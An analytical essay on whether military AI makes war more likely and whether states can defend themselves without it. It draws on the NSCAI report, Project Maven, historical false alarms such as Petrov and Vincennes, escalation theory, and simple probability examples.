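# Military AI and the risk of war: does AI in military decisions make war more likely, and can a country defend itself without it?

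## The two claims and the terms needed to judge them

Military artificial intelligence is software that does some of the military work that once took human judgment, such as picking out vehicles in drone footage, ranking targets, guiding weapons, and telling real missile warnings from false ones. People who write about its effect on war and peace often make two claims together. One is that AI systems that advise or act in a crisis, especially badly designed ones, can cause escalation that nobody intended. The other is that a country that refuses AI cannot defend itself against rivals that use it.

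The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a temporary body that Congress created, made both claims in its *Final Report* in March 2021. In the executive summary, it called defending without AI against adversaries who have it and operate at machine speed "an invitation to disaster". On the next page, it warned that the "global, unchecked use" of AI-enabled and autonomous weapons "could increase risks of unintended conflict escalation and crisis instability".

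Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. The other thirteen members included Safra Catz of Oracle, Andrew Jassy of Amazon and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, so firms that sell computing to the US government had several seats. The charter also favoured developing AI, since Congress told the commission to consider how the United States could keep its technological advantage in the field, as Klare (2021) reported in *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*. Klare connects the commission's escalation warning with arms-control experts, who told its representatives in November 2020 that heavy reliance on AI in command systems could lead to hasty escalation, and possibly to early and unintended nuclear use. The Arms Control Association organised that meeting and also published Klare's article,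 so his account of the experts' influence is not independent.

The two statements do not conflict in principle, because the first is about one country that abstains while its rivals adopt, and the second is about a world in which everyone adopts and nobody checks the systems. In their chapter on weapons, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, the commissioners connected the two by expecting military and even humanitarian benefit from systems that are "properly designed, tested, and utilized", and seeing the danger mainly in systems that other countries would field without that care.

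Much depends on that condition, and the same chapter gives a reason to doubt that it will hold. The commissioners wrote that if success in battle comes to depend on AI, states may feel pressure to field new and untested systems quickly, and to prefer designs that react faster, which leave people less time to oversee them. They were discussing Russia and China, but the United States would face the same pressure.

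The "disaster" sentence is also narrower than it looks. The commissioners listed it alongside cyber and disinformation attacks, drone swarms and missiles, all of which can come too fast or in numbers too large for human operators to handle. A government could accept that it needs AI against all of these, let machines shoot down drones, and still bar the staff who advise a president on whether to retaliate from using AI. Whether either claim is right therefore depends a good deal on which military job AI is doing.

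### Where AI enters military decisions

**Intelligence and warning** is the work of finding out what the other side has and what it is doing. The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to have software detect, tag and track objects and people in the mass of footage from its drones and satellites. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) quotes Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer and a former head of the project, as saying the software was needed because people who stare at a screen for sixteen hours get tired and miss things. Around 2022 the Pentagon began to divide the work among the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and two of its own offices, and all three have told the public little since. The public does not know how far such detections feed into warnings of an attack on the United States itself.

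**Decision support for commanders.** A decision-support system is software that gathers and ranks information or proposes actions, while a person decides. Project Maven grew into one called the Maven Smart System, supplied by the company Palantir. It puts many data feeds on one map, tracks targets, recommends available weapons and, according to DefenseScoop, cuts the time from detection to strike from hours to minutes or less. The Pentagon signed a contract for it worth up to $480 million in May 2024 and raised the limit to nearly $1.3 billion a year later. By March 2026 the US military was using it in every combatant command, the large headquarters that run American operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). In September a Pentagon official put the number of users at more than 100,000 (Harper, 2026, *More than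 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). On 1 October the Marine Corps extended access to all its commands, including reserves (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

Maven's spread is easier to document than how it is used. When DefenseScoop asked the eleven combatant commands about Maven, several referred its reporters to the Pentagon, which declined to comment, citing operational security. One of those commands was Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces. So there is good reason to think that Strategic Command has the software, but there is no public account of what it does with it.

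**Weapons and defences that act on their own.** An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Patriot, an American air and missile defence system in service since the 1980s, can engage incoming missiles automatically while its crew supervises. It is far older than the current wave of machine learning, so a weapon can have either autonomy or AI without the other. It is harder to tell how autonomous newer weapons are. *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, a 2025 paper by Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), says that Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones against Russian bomber bases and an early-warning radar. "AI-enabled" may mean anything from help with navigation to the choice of a target. The Chinese firm Ziyan claims in its advertising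 that its Blowfish A3 armed drone can carry out lethal strikes autonomously. The commissioners of the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) thought that outsiders could not tell how autonomous such weapons were without access to their code, and that no state was likely to grant it.

**Nuclear command and control** covers the people, sensors, links and procedures through which a state warns, orders and restrains its nuclear forces. SIPRI's researchers list functions that AI might take on here (detecting threats early, targeting, advising on use) but name no system in service. The NSCAI commissioners could cite only public reports that Russia had once installed a "dead hand", a system to automate the authorisation of a nuclear launch. Just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states have said explicitly that they intend to keep human control over decisions to use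 nuclear weapons. A president who decides alone, but relies on a warning that software compiled, would still meet that pledge. The commissioners wanted a firm American statement that only humans may authorise nuclear use, but they added in a note to the same passage that AI should assist with early warning, with launch detection and with combining sensors to weed out false detections.

These four areas overlap in practice. American early-warning satellites watch for both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks, and Russia's Iskander launcher fires missiles that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads. Analysts call this entanglement. An AI-assisted cyberattack on such a satellite, meant to help in a conventional battle, could look to the United States like the start of a nuclear attack. This is why Chernavskikh and Palayer devote their paper to AI *outside* nuclear systems.

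### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as significant. The other side may not know where that threshold is. During NATO's 1995 air campaign in Bosnia, planners chose Tomahawk cruise missiles for one air-defence target for practical reasons, but Serb leaders saw the use of a new weapon as a major escalation. Escalation can be vertical, with heavier weapons or more sensitive targets, or horizontal, with new places and domains. Analysts at HCSS, a research institute in The Hague, add that escalation tends to lead to more escalation, whatever started it, because once a crisis has begun, not losing becomes a goal in itself.

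Escalation is deliberate when leaders knowingly cross a threshold because they expect to gain from it. Germany did this in the First World War when it turned to unrestricted submarine warfare, hoping to cripple the British economy.

Inadvertent escalation happens when one side acts deliberately but does not foresee the effect on the other. In late 1950, United Nations forces under American command advanced north in Korea. Washington had considered and dismissed the possibility that China would intervene, but China then sent in its army. Historians long assumed that the approach to the Yalu river, on the Chinese border, had provoked China. Later work in Chinese records suggests that the threshold was the 38th parallel, much further south, so the Americans had misjudged both whether China would intervene and what would provoke it.

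Accidental escalation comes from an act that no responsible leader chose, such as a malfunction or an unauthorised strike. On 24 August 1940 a few German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force bombed Berlin the next night, and that raid contributed to the German decision to bomb British cities systematically. Every step after the accident was somebody's decision, and this is true of most accidents that people fear could start a war.

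The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Threats can deter deliberate escalation, but they do little against inadvertent escalation, because the side that escalates lacks information about its opponent and does not realize it is crossing a threshold. The remedies for accidents are testing, safeguards and procedure. The causes that the NSCAI commissioners gave for unintended escalation include both accidental and inadvertent ones. Accidents can happen when systems fail to perform as intended, or when two armies' systems interact in ways nobody tested. Inadvertent escalation can happen even when every component works, if machines or people misread the other side's signals. AI can also make deliberate escalation more attractive, which the word "unintended" leaves out, if a leader concludes from its output, rightly or wrongly, that a quick strike will succeed.

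Knowing that a person approved a strike is not enough to tell which kind of escalation has taken place. If software mislabels a bus as a missile launcher and an officer approves the strike, the officer chose to strike, but nobody chose to hit a bus.

### Crisis stability, deterrence and the security dilemma

Deterrence means persuading an adversary not to attack by making it seem that the attack would do the adversary too much harm or be too likely to fail. Crisis stability means that neither side in a crisis gains by striking first or fears that the other side would gain by doing so. Deterrence can hold while crisis stability is poor, as in the following example, which uses invented numbers.

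Suppose that each of two states rates its loss as 0 in peace, 100 in a war the enemy starts, and 80 in a war it starts itself. Both prefer peace, so neither has a reason to attack unless it fears that the other will. A state that thinks the enemy will attack with probability *p* expects to lose 100*p* by waiting, so it does better to strike first once *p* passes 0.8. If both sides then get surveillance software that finds the other's missiles well enough to reduce the loss from starting a war to 40, each will strike once *p* passes 0.4, even though both still prefer peace. Each also knows that the other is making the same calculation, which raises *p*.

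Second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack, keeps the threshold high. If the victim can always retaliate, attacking first does little to protect the attacker. Chernavskikh and Palayer worry that better surveillance and autonomous weapons will erode this ability, or make governments believe it has been eroded. They expect the larger and more varied arsenals to remain able to survive a first strike in the near term, but see more danger for smaller forces such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea.

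Stability against arms races is a separate condition, in which neither side sees a reason to build more or newer weapons in peacetime. A state with a small arsenal that adds well-hidden missiles may make the next crisis safer, because its rival gains less by striking first, but may also set off a new round of weapons building. SIPRI's researchers think China's nuclear build-up is probably driven partly by concern about American conventional forces, which the researchers expect to become increasingly autonomous. If they are right, the prospect of military AI is already adding to an arms race, but we can't tell from that alone whether a crisis over Taiwan has become more dangerous.

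Arms races often grow out of the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to become safer make another state less safe, and that state responds in kind. The dilemma is most severe when outsiders cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones, as is the case with much military AI. For example, software that tracks missile launchers can help protect a city, but it can also help plan a strike to disarm an opponent. A rival that cannot inspect the code has to prepare for such a strike.

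The NSCAI commissioners came close to this idea when they discussed automated nuclear launch. They argued that countries would have less incentive to build risky launch systems if they were confident that others were not building them. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which each side prefers restraint as long as the other shows it too. The commissioners called it "a classic prisoner's dilemma", but in that game each side does better by building the weapon whatever the other does, so reassurance changes nothing. In an assurance game, even a promise that nobody can verify may help.

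The assurance reading is plausible for nuclear launch. Few leaders want a machine that can start a nuclear war without them, though the commissioners noted that a leadership might if it trusted machines more than its own people to carry out a launch order. The reading seems less plausible for drone swarms and missile defence. A government might well want software that wins battles even if all its rivals gave theirs up, in which case promises alone would achieve little.

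### Three separate questions

In advice on educating American officers, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, defined escalation risk as both the probability and the consequence of an enemy responding with more intense force or widening the confrontation (CNAS, 2022). Arguments about AI and war often fail to separate probability from consequence, or either one from the chance that war breaks out at all. There are three separate questions: whether AI makes war more likely to start, whether it makes a war already under way grow, and whether it makes war more destructive. AI could raise one of these risks while lowering another.

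Evidence on how wars start would come from the history of crises, including those that ended peacefully, from records of false alarms, and from experiments that put officials through the same crisis with and without AI advice. The history is somewhat reassuring. CNAS's *Wars Are Not Accidents* (2024), an excerpt from a *Foreign Affairs* article, argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare because leaders look for ways out. In 1962 American policymakers held back after Soviet troops in Cuba shot down a US spy plane, and in April 2024 a large Iranian drone and missile attack on Israel did not lead to full-scale war. In a 1960s memorandum for the RAND Corporation, Bernard Brodie, an early American theorist of nuclear strategy, similarly judged accidental war possible but less likely than some supposed. He also assumed that leaders can usually tell an accidental outbreak from a deliberate attack,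 and took this as a reason to lower estimates of the risk of uncontrolled escalation. In all these cases people had time to think and some idea of what the other side intended. The worry is that AI will take away some of both, and we cannot tell from crises without AI how much that would matter.

Growth is easier to observe, because current wars provide evidence about thresholds. Russia's revised nuclear doctrine of 2024 puts more emphasis on attacks from the air and space as grounds for nuclear use, and it explicitly includes drones. Chernavskikh and Palayer connect the change with drone incursions during the war in Ukraine. The stated threshold did shift, but this is weak evidence about AI, since remotely piloted drones over Russian bases might have led to the same text, and Russia has not used a nuclear weapon in response. Better evidence would compare how opponents react to similar attacks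 with and without autonomy. So far, such comparisons come mostly from war games and simulations.

The useful measures of destructiveness are targets struck per day, deaths, and the length of wars. US officials say they used Maven to find and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, which is evidence about the pace of the war but not about why it began. More precise targeting could make war less destructive. The NSCAI commissioners cited a study in which misidentified targets accounted for about half of the incidents in Afghanistan where US forces caused civilian casualties, and they hoped better recognition software would cut such errors. AI could plausibly make each strike less harmful while greatly increasing the number of strikes.

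The claim that a country needs AI to defend itself is about who would win a war, and the evidence for it would be how well forces with AI perform against forces without it. The claim also matters to whether wars start, because a country that looks unable to defend itself is a more tempting target. Anyone estimating AI's overall effect on the risk of war therefore has to weigh the attacks that AI-assisted defences deter against the wars that AI-assisted mistakes start, but attacks that governments decide against seldom appear in records.

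## The case that AI in military decisions makes war more likely

Most people who hold this view worry that AI will help cause a war, not that it will start one by itself. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026), Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people judge risk, and Lin, a security scholar at Stanford, argue that current AI systems could bring about a war by adding to weaknesses that people already show in a crisis. Leaders have mental blind spots, each side's moves provoke the other's, and more information arrives than anyone can take in. SIPRI's researchers similarly think that decision-support systems add to nuclear risk more by taking away what people need to use their judgment than by removing people.

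The argument is that people will start the war, in a hurry and on bad information. In AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, Peter W. Singer objects that fear of AI launching nuclear weapons draws attention away from more realistic threats. He may be right about public debate, but his objection does not apply to this argument.

The argument that AI in military decisions makes war more likely has four parts. AI may leave leaders less time to decide, produce warnings that are false or misread, cause two sides' automated systems to react to each other in untested ways, and recommend action for reasons nobody can see. Each part depends on its own premises, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

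### Less time to decide

In battle, the side that finds a target, decides and fires first usually has the advantage, and AI can shorten all three steps. If one side speeds up, its rival has to speed up too or risk losing its forces. As the machines get faster, people account for a larger share of the time taken, so commanders come under pressure to decide more quickly or to let a machine act without a person's approval. People in a hurry check and consult less, and are more likely to mistake an ambiguous move for an attack. Johnson (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, applies this argument to nuclear-armed rivals and worries that the race to respond will push diplomacy aside.

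The premise about competition has support from people who favour military AI. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) quotes Robert Work, later the vice chair of the NSCAI, as saying in March 2016 that the United States would delegate authority to machines only for things faster than human reaction, such as cyber or electronic warfare. In the same remarks he conceded that a competitor might be more willing to delegate, and that the United States would then have to decide how to compete. Altmann, a physicist, and Sauer, a political scientist, both belong to a group that campaigns for robot arms control, so Work's concession is stronger evidence for the premise than their own view would be.

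The shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 illustrates the premise about hurry. On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when its radar picked up an aircraft that had just taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airport shared by Iran's air force and civilian airlines. The ship's Aegis system, the US Navy's most advanced for tracking and engaging aircraft, correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but crew members took it for an F-14 fighter and told the captain that it was descending towards them. The crew sent several radio warnings and got no answer. About seven minutes after take-off the ship fired two missiles and destroyed the aircraft, an Airbus on a scheduled flight to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The navy's investigators concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that the crew, under stress, had unconsciously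 fitted the data to the attack they expected.

So people in a hurry can misjudge even when the computer in front of them has the right answer. The case is weaker evidence about what AI would add, because the gun battle and the airliner's speed left the crew so little time, and checking the Aegis data carefully might have saved the airliner. The killing of 290 civilians also didn't widen the war. Iran, which had been fighting Iraq for almost eight years, accepted a ceasefire about two weeks later.

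Fast software can also save time. If a program sorts the sensor data in ten seconds instead of five minutes, the commander has almost five more minutes to think. But in a fight between drones or missile batteries, a commander who uses those minutes to think may lose if the enemy acts at once. The American use of Maven against Iran also suggests that armies will use much of the saved time to strike more targets.

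Missile flight time limits how long leaders have to respond to a nuclear warning. Altmann and Sauer put it at 10 to 30 minutes for ballistic missiles fired from submarines or between continents. AI does not shorten the flight time, so faster analysis could give a president more time to decide. Leaders have less time in a conflict between neighbours such as India and Pakistan, whose missiles have less far to fly. The pressure to act quickly also depends on how a country keeps its weapons. Russia and the United States can launch some missiles within minutes, on warning alone, while China and India typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime. SIPRI's researchers expect this to give China and India more protection against a hasty mistake.

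The argument from time is therefore strongest for conventional fighting. It applies to nuclear decisions mainly when that fighting moves so fast that leaders no longer know what their own forces have hit or why the enemy is responding.

### False and misread warnings

A warning system can report something that is not there or misidentify a real object. Either error can lead to war if leaders believe the report, think that waiting would do them serious harm, and act before anyone finds the mistake. The United States and the Soviet Union had at least four such errors between 1979 and 1983, none of which led to war.

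On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence headquarters in Colorado and at the Pentagon showed a large Soviet missile attack because someone had fed a test scenario into the live computer system. Fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, though the president was not on board. Officers checked the raw data from satellites and radars, found no sign of missiles, and judged the alarm false within minutes.

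On 3 June 1980, American military displays showed a changing number of incoming missiles, and bomber crews started their engines. Three days later it happened again. The system constantly sent test messages reporting zero missiles, and a failing chip that cost less than a dollar had changed some of the zeros to twos.

The Soviet false alarm came at a more dangerous time. On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people, and relations with the United States were very bad. On 26 September a new Soviet satellite system reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, doubted that the United States would begin a nuclear war with five missiles. He also distrusted the new system, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches, so he decided not to report an attack. The satellites had apparently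 mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for the flames of rockets.

How much a leader should trust such an alarm depends on how accurate the sensor is and how likely an attack was before the alarm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sensor detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. Suppose also that in quiet times the chance of an attack on a given day is 1 in 100,000. Over ten million such days, there would be about 100 attacks. The sensor would detect 99 of them and give about 1,000 false alarms, so only 99 of roughly 1,100 alarms, or about 9%, would be real.

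Now suppose a crisis begins and leaders put the chance of an attack on a given day at 1 in 1,000. Ten million such days would bring 10,000 attacks. The sensor would detect 9,900 of them and again give about 1,000 false alarms, so the probability that an alarm is real is now about 91%. In general, this probability is *dq* / (*dq* + *f*(1 − *q*)), where *q* is the chance of attack before the alarm, *d* is the share of attacks that the sensor detects and *f* is the rate of false alarms.

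The sensor gives false alarms as often as before. The same alarm is more dangerous in a tense week because leaders already consider an attack more likely. Take again the two states that fear each other's first strike, for which attacking first became the better choice once the probability of an enemy attack passed 80%. An alarm that leaders think is 9% likely to be real falls far below that level, while one they think is 91% likely to be real is above it. Leaders may also have misjudged the crisis. If the true chance of an attack is still 1 in 100,000, ten out of eleven alarms are false, but leaders will treat each one as 91% likely to be real.

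A second sensor can help a great deal. Suppose that a radar of the same quality looks for the missiles and sees none.

| Chance of attack that leaders assume beforehand | Probability of attack after one alarm | Probability after the second sensor sees nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 9% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91% | 9% |

The officers in Colorado had this kind of evidence, and so did Petrov. It takes time to arrive, because ground radar cannot detect a missile until it rises above the horizon, so a shortage of time also makes false alarms more dangerous. The calculation assumes that the two sensors fail independently. If one program merges the satellite and radar data into a single assessment, a fault in that program can make it look as if both sensors agree.

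Skeptics can reply that someone caught every one of these errors, and that a good program might have caught them sooner by comparing the sensors at once. But four alarms are too few to show that the risk was low. If each had a one in five chance of leading to war, there was still about a 41% chance that all four would end peacefully.

A better program might well have dealt with the faulty chip, but it would have more trouble with a crisis unlike anything in its training and test data. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) lists the difference between peacetime and crisis data among the key challenges in making AI safe for nuclear decisions. In a crisis both sides move forces, hold exercises and jam each other's radars. If that made false alarms ten times as common, the 91% in the example would fall to about 50%, but leaders who relied on the peacetime tests would still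 think it was 91%. An enemy, or a third party that wanted the two sides to fight, might also feed the program false data.

Misread warnings are harder to prevent through better engineering. SIPRI's researchers distinguish puzzles, which AI can often solve with enough data, from mysteries, such as what a government intends. Software can predict where a ballistic missile will land because the missile obeys physical laws. But even complete data on an enemy's tanks may not show whether its government will use them, and the government itself may not have decided.

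### Two automated forces reacting to each other

Altmann and Sauer imagine two hostile states placing swarms of armed drones close to each other in a severe crisis. To survive a surprise attack, each swarm's software would have to dodge or fire back within a split second of detecting signs of one. A sudden turn, a malfunction or sun glint that resembles a rocket flame could make one swarm fire, and the other would then respond to a real attack. However thoroughly engineers tested their own swarm, they could not test it against the enemy's actual software, which the enemy keeps secret and can change overnight.

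Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons at the Center for a New American Security, has called such a runaway clash a "flash war". Altmann and Sauer quote his view that which swarm wins may depend more on better algorithms and faster reactions than on better drones. If he is right, a commander who makes a swarm pause for human approval gives up some of its advantage.

Scharre's phrase alludes to the "flash crash" on the US stock market on 6 May 2010. According to US market regulators, an investment firm used a computer program to sell futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion, at a pace that depended on trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders' programs bought many of the contracts and quickly sold them on to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the firm's program sold faster. The Dow Jones index fell to almost 1,000 points, or about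 9%, below the previous day's close, and much of the fall took only a few minutes. Then an automatic safeguard paused trading in the contracts for five seconds, buyers returned, and the market soon recovered most of its losses. Economists still dispute how much each of these programs contributed.

A smaller case shows more clearly how automated systems can escalate against each other. In April 2011 the price of an out-of-print biology textbook on Amazon reached $23.7 million. The biologist Michael Eisen worked out that one seller's program kept its price just below the other's, while the other program kept its own price about 27% above the first. Each rule made sense on its own, but together they raised both prices by more than a quarter in every round, without a single sale, until one of the sellers stepped in.

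There are good reasons to doubt that armies would behave like this. Drones have to fly to their targets and they run out of ammunition, whereas a trading program can act thousands of times before anyone notices. Commanders also have a strong interest in not shooting their own side. Altmann and Sauer acknowledge that the risk of fratricide too fast for anyone to stop gives armies a reason to keep people in the chain of decisions. If two swarms did destroy each other over an empty stretch of sea, the governments could still call it an accident.

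Altmann and Sauer reply that a stock exchange has an authority that can stop everyone at once, while states do not. An army that pauses its swarm alone, while the enemy's keeps firing, may lose it. This is a good answer to the idea that each side could install its own safeguard, but a weaker answer to the point about governments, because a war needs leaders who decide to go on after the first clash, and the stock market involves no similar decision.

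Johnson tries to fill this gap with a fictional "2030 Flash War". A Taiwanese patrol boat collides with a Chinese autonomous vessel, and China's command software classifies the collision as a provocation and recommends sending drones and mobilising missile defences. Taiwan's software classifies these steps as aggression and automatically deploys coastal missile batteries. Within 48 hours there is a limited nuclear exchange. The early steps are plausible enough, but 48 hours is much longer than the minutes Petrov had, and Johnson has to stipulate that the operators are overwhelmed and that diplomacy stops playing a role. He offers the story to explore possible paths to war, which is a fair use of fiction, but it can't be used to estimate how likely this path is.

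Altmann and Sauer also concede that this kind of escalation needs automated forces on both sides. If only one side has them, its swarm has nothing to interact with at that speed. A country that refused to field such weapons would therefore remove this danger from its own crises, though it might look easier to defeat as a result.

### Opaque advice that favours acting

SIPRI's researchers divide decision-support systems into those that describe a situation, those that predict what will happen and those that recommend what to do. Recommendations most obviously affect decisions, but descriptions can too. An officer who sees an unidentified ship shown in red on a map already has a reason to treat the ship as hostile.

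Commanders often cannot see how a modern AI system reached a result, so they cannot tell whether it left out something important. People tend to accept a machine's output anyway, which is called automation bias. If the system also leans towards recommending action, the argument goes, forces will act in cases where a better-informed commander would have waited.

The claim that the output favours action needs the most support, because an opaque program could just as easily recommend waiting. SIPRI's researchers cite a 2024 study in which language models often chose more escalatory options than people did. A simpler reason to expect this bias is that armies buy much of this software to find targets and threats, so its false results will often be targets or threats that do not exist, and such mistakes lead people to fire.

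The Patriot air defence system made mistakes of this kind in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March a Patriot battery in Kuwait classified a British Tornado jet returning from a mission as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery had no working link to the wider network that might have identified the aircraft, and its crew had about a minute to decide. They fired and killed both airmen. On 2 April Patriot units tracked a ballistic missile that did not exist and launched interceptors, which hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, later found that the Patriot was largely automatic and that the army had trained its crews to trust the software.

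The crews could see the label on their screens but had little chance to discover how poorly it matched the aircraft. The victims were allies, so there was no enemy government to retaliate. The same error against a Russian or Chinese aircraft during a crisis could have had much worse consequences.

In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported for CNN that an intelligence report about a Chinese ship supposedly carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme had circulated across the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. According to the summary in Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, an analyst at the US special operations command for the Pacific had used a chatbot to combine public information with secret intercepts, and the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the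 findings into a standard intelligence report, and officials treated it like any other. Two of CNN's sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and that aircraft were already in the air. Officials then looked more closely at the report, discovered how the analyst had produced it, and stopped the operation.

CNN's sources are unnamed, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. CNN could not establish what the cargo was or which chatbot the analyst had used. One source said the report "almost started a war", but that is a guess about how China would have reacted to a boarding. It is more certain, if the sources are right, that a chatbot's mistake nearly caused an armed operation against a nuclear-armed state, without any AI in a weapon or nuclear command post.

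AI has made it easier for a weak claim to pass for a strong one. Intelligence was already opaque, since presidents and generals rarely see the raw evidence and depend on summaries by people they have never met, who are sometimes badly wrong. The chatbot can therefore be seen as one more unreliable source, and the normal check caught it. But a commander can ask a human analyst how sure she is and what would change her mind. In this case, the second use of AI made a guess look like a finished report, and readers had no sign that they should ask such questions. Officials who know these systems told CNN that the government has no single standard for checking what AI produces.

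Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, compares the case of the Chinese ship with Petrov's. Many people think of Petrov when they ask for a "human in the loop", meaning a person who must approve the use of force. People were involved at every step in the ship case too, and for some time they passed the error on. Petrov had reasons to doubt his machine and evidence to check it against, neither of which is guaranteed by requiring human approval.

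### What the older cases can tell us about modern AI

None of the systems that failed between 1979 and 2010 used modern AI, meaning software that learns from large amounts of data. The computers in Colorado displayed what other machines sent them. Aegis and Patriot applied rules that engineers had written, as did most of the trading programs. We can therefore learn little from these cases about how often or in what way a modern system would fail. Such a system might detect that radar had not confirmed a satellite alarm, but it might also make an error that no engineer would have thought to look for.

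Most of the evidence from these cases is about how people behave. The crew of the *Vincennes* misread a correct display because they expected an attack, and the Patriot crews accepted a false label because they had a minute to decide and had learned to trust the machine. Neither reaction depends much on the kind of software that produced the display. The 2010 crash shows that programs that each follow their own rules can cause damage together, whether a person wrote the rules or a machine learned them. It is therefore reasonable to apply these lessons from the old systems to the new ones.

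These cases are famous because they went wrong, so we cannot use them to estimate how often disasters happen. Nobody keeps a comparable record of the times Aegis helped a crew recognise an airliner.

None of these failures led to a war, which also counts against the argument, but each happened in circumstances that limited the damage. In 1979, 1980 and 1983 there was time to check other evidence. In 1988 Iran, which lost the airliner, was exhausted and far weaker than the United States. In 2003 the victims were allies, and in 2010 an exchange could halt trading. Anyone who argues that AI makes war more likely has to show that it will remove such protections or be used where they do not exist. That is reasonable to expect with opposing drone swarms, which would have no common authority and very little time. It is much less clear for nuclear warning, where governments can choose to keep a second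 sensor and the time needed to check it.

### Would good design remove the danger?

To see how much of the danger comes from bad design, imagine that every system does exactly what its specification requires.

Equipment that worked as specified would prevent the chip failure of 1980 and the stray test data of 1979, but not the false alarms in the worked example. The sensor in that example met its specification, which allowed one false alarm in 10,000 days, and any sensor good enough to catch nearly all attacks will sometimes report one that isn't happening. Better engineering can make false alarms rarer, but it can't stop leaders from overestimating the chance of an attack or establish what an enemy intends.

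Making military AI more reliable would not give people more time to decide, because the loss of time comes from systems that work well. If one army's software becomes faster and more reliable, its rival has more reason to hurry. The risk from two automated forces reacting to each other would also remain. In the 2010 stock market flash crash, the selling program did what its owners had told it to do. Similarly, a specification for one side's drones cannot cover how the other side's drones will behave. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) made its hopes for autonomous weapons depend on proper testing, but no country can carry out the most important test because it would need the enemy's software.

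Opaque advice is the danger that design can reduce most. Developers can make a program show its sources and uncertainty, and mark which parts of a report a machine wrote. Such a label might have stopped the operation against the Chinese ship much earlier. But SIPRI's researchers point out that even people who fully understand a system may be unable to check its output if the decision is urgent or the data is too complex.

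A critic could answer that a system which gives its crew one minute *is* badly designed. A system can be badly designed because it doesn't meet its specification or because the specification itself is wrong. The Patriot that shot down the Tornado had the second fault. British investigators found that its rules for recognising an anti-radiation missile were very broad, and the jet matched them. Calling such a system badly designed is useful as long as someone can say in advance what the specification should have been. If people say it only after the system has contributed to a war, it explains nothing and doesn't help a government choose what to buy.

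Altmann and Sauer also describe a danger that grows as the weapons improve. Drones keep a country's own soldiers out of harm's way, which makes it politically easier to use force. They can be cheap enough to throw away, and large swarms may be very hard to defend against. Altmann and Sauer accept that a low price alone does not make governments use a weapon, but they think these three features together give a strong incentive to attack first. Such an attack would be deliberate, not the result of a false alarm or misunderstanding. Better testing would make it more tempting, because leaders would have more reason to expect it to work.

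## The case that defence without AI is untenable

If cheap drone swarms tempt governments to attack first, as Altmann and Sauer fear, the countries they might attack need a way to stop them. People who think that no country can defend itself without AI start from this need. Their argument has four premises:

1. Rivals will field military AI whatever one's own country does.
2. Some of their attacks will come too fast, or in numbers too great, for people to handle.
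3. Only AI can stop such attacks.
4. A country that cannot stop them will lose a war, or give in to threats in order to avoid one.

Someone can accept every danger described so far and still conclude that refusing AI would be worse. But this argument holds only if "AI" means the same thing throughout. Evidence that a country needs automated weapons that follow fixed rules is not evidence that it needs software that learns from data.

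### Who makes the argument

The best-known version of this argument comes from the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, whose commissioners warned in 2021 that US forces could lose their technical advantage within a decade unless they adopted AI faster. When the commissioners approved their report, Robert Work told a public meeting that America's main military rivals were "really all in" on military AI, according to The Debrief's *U.S. Unprepared For Coming AI Threat, National Security Commission Finds*. The commissioners also warned, in a chapter summary titled *AI and Warfare*, that if some allies adopted AI and others didn't, their forces would find it harder to fight together. A small country that refused AI might then lose some of the help it was counting on.

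Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, went further in January 2026, when he told commanders that military AI was a race and that "speed wins". In the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, he wrote that they had to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means that a system pursues the aims its makers intended. Hegseth does not define the word, and he may partly have meant agreement between offices, since much of his memorandum is about removing bureaucratic obstacles. He gives no estimate of the two risks he compares.

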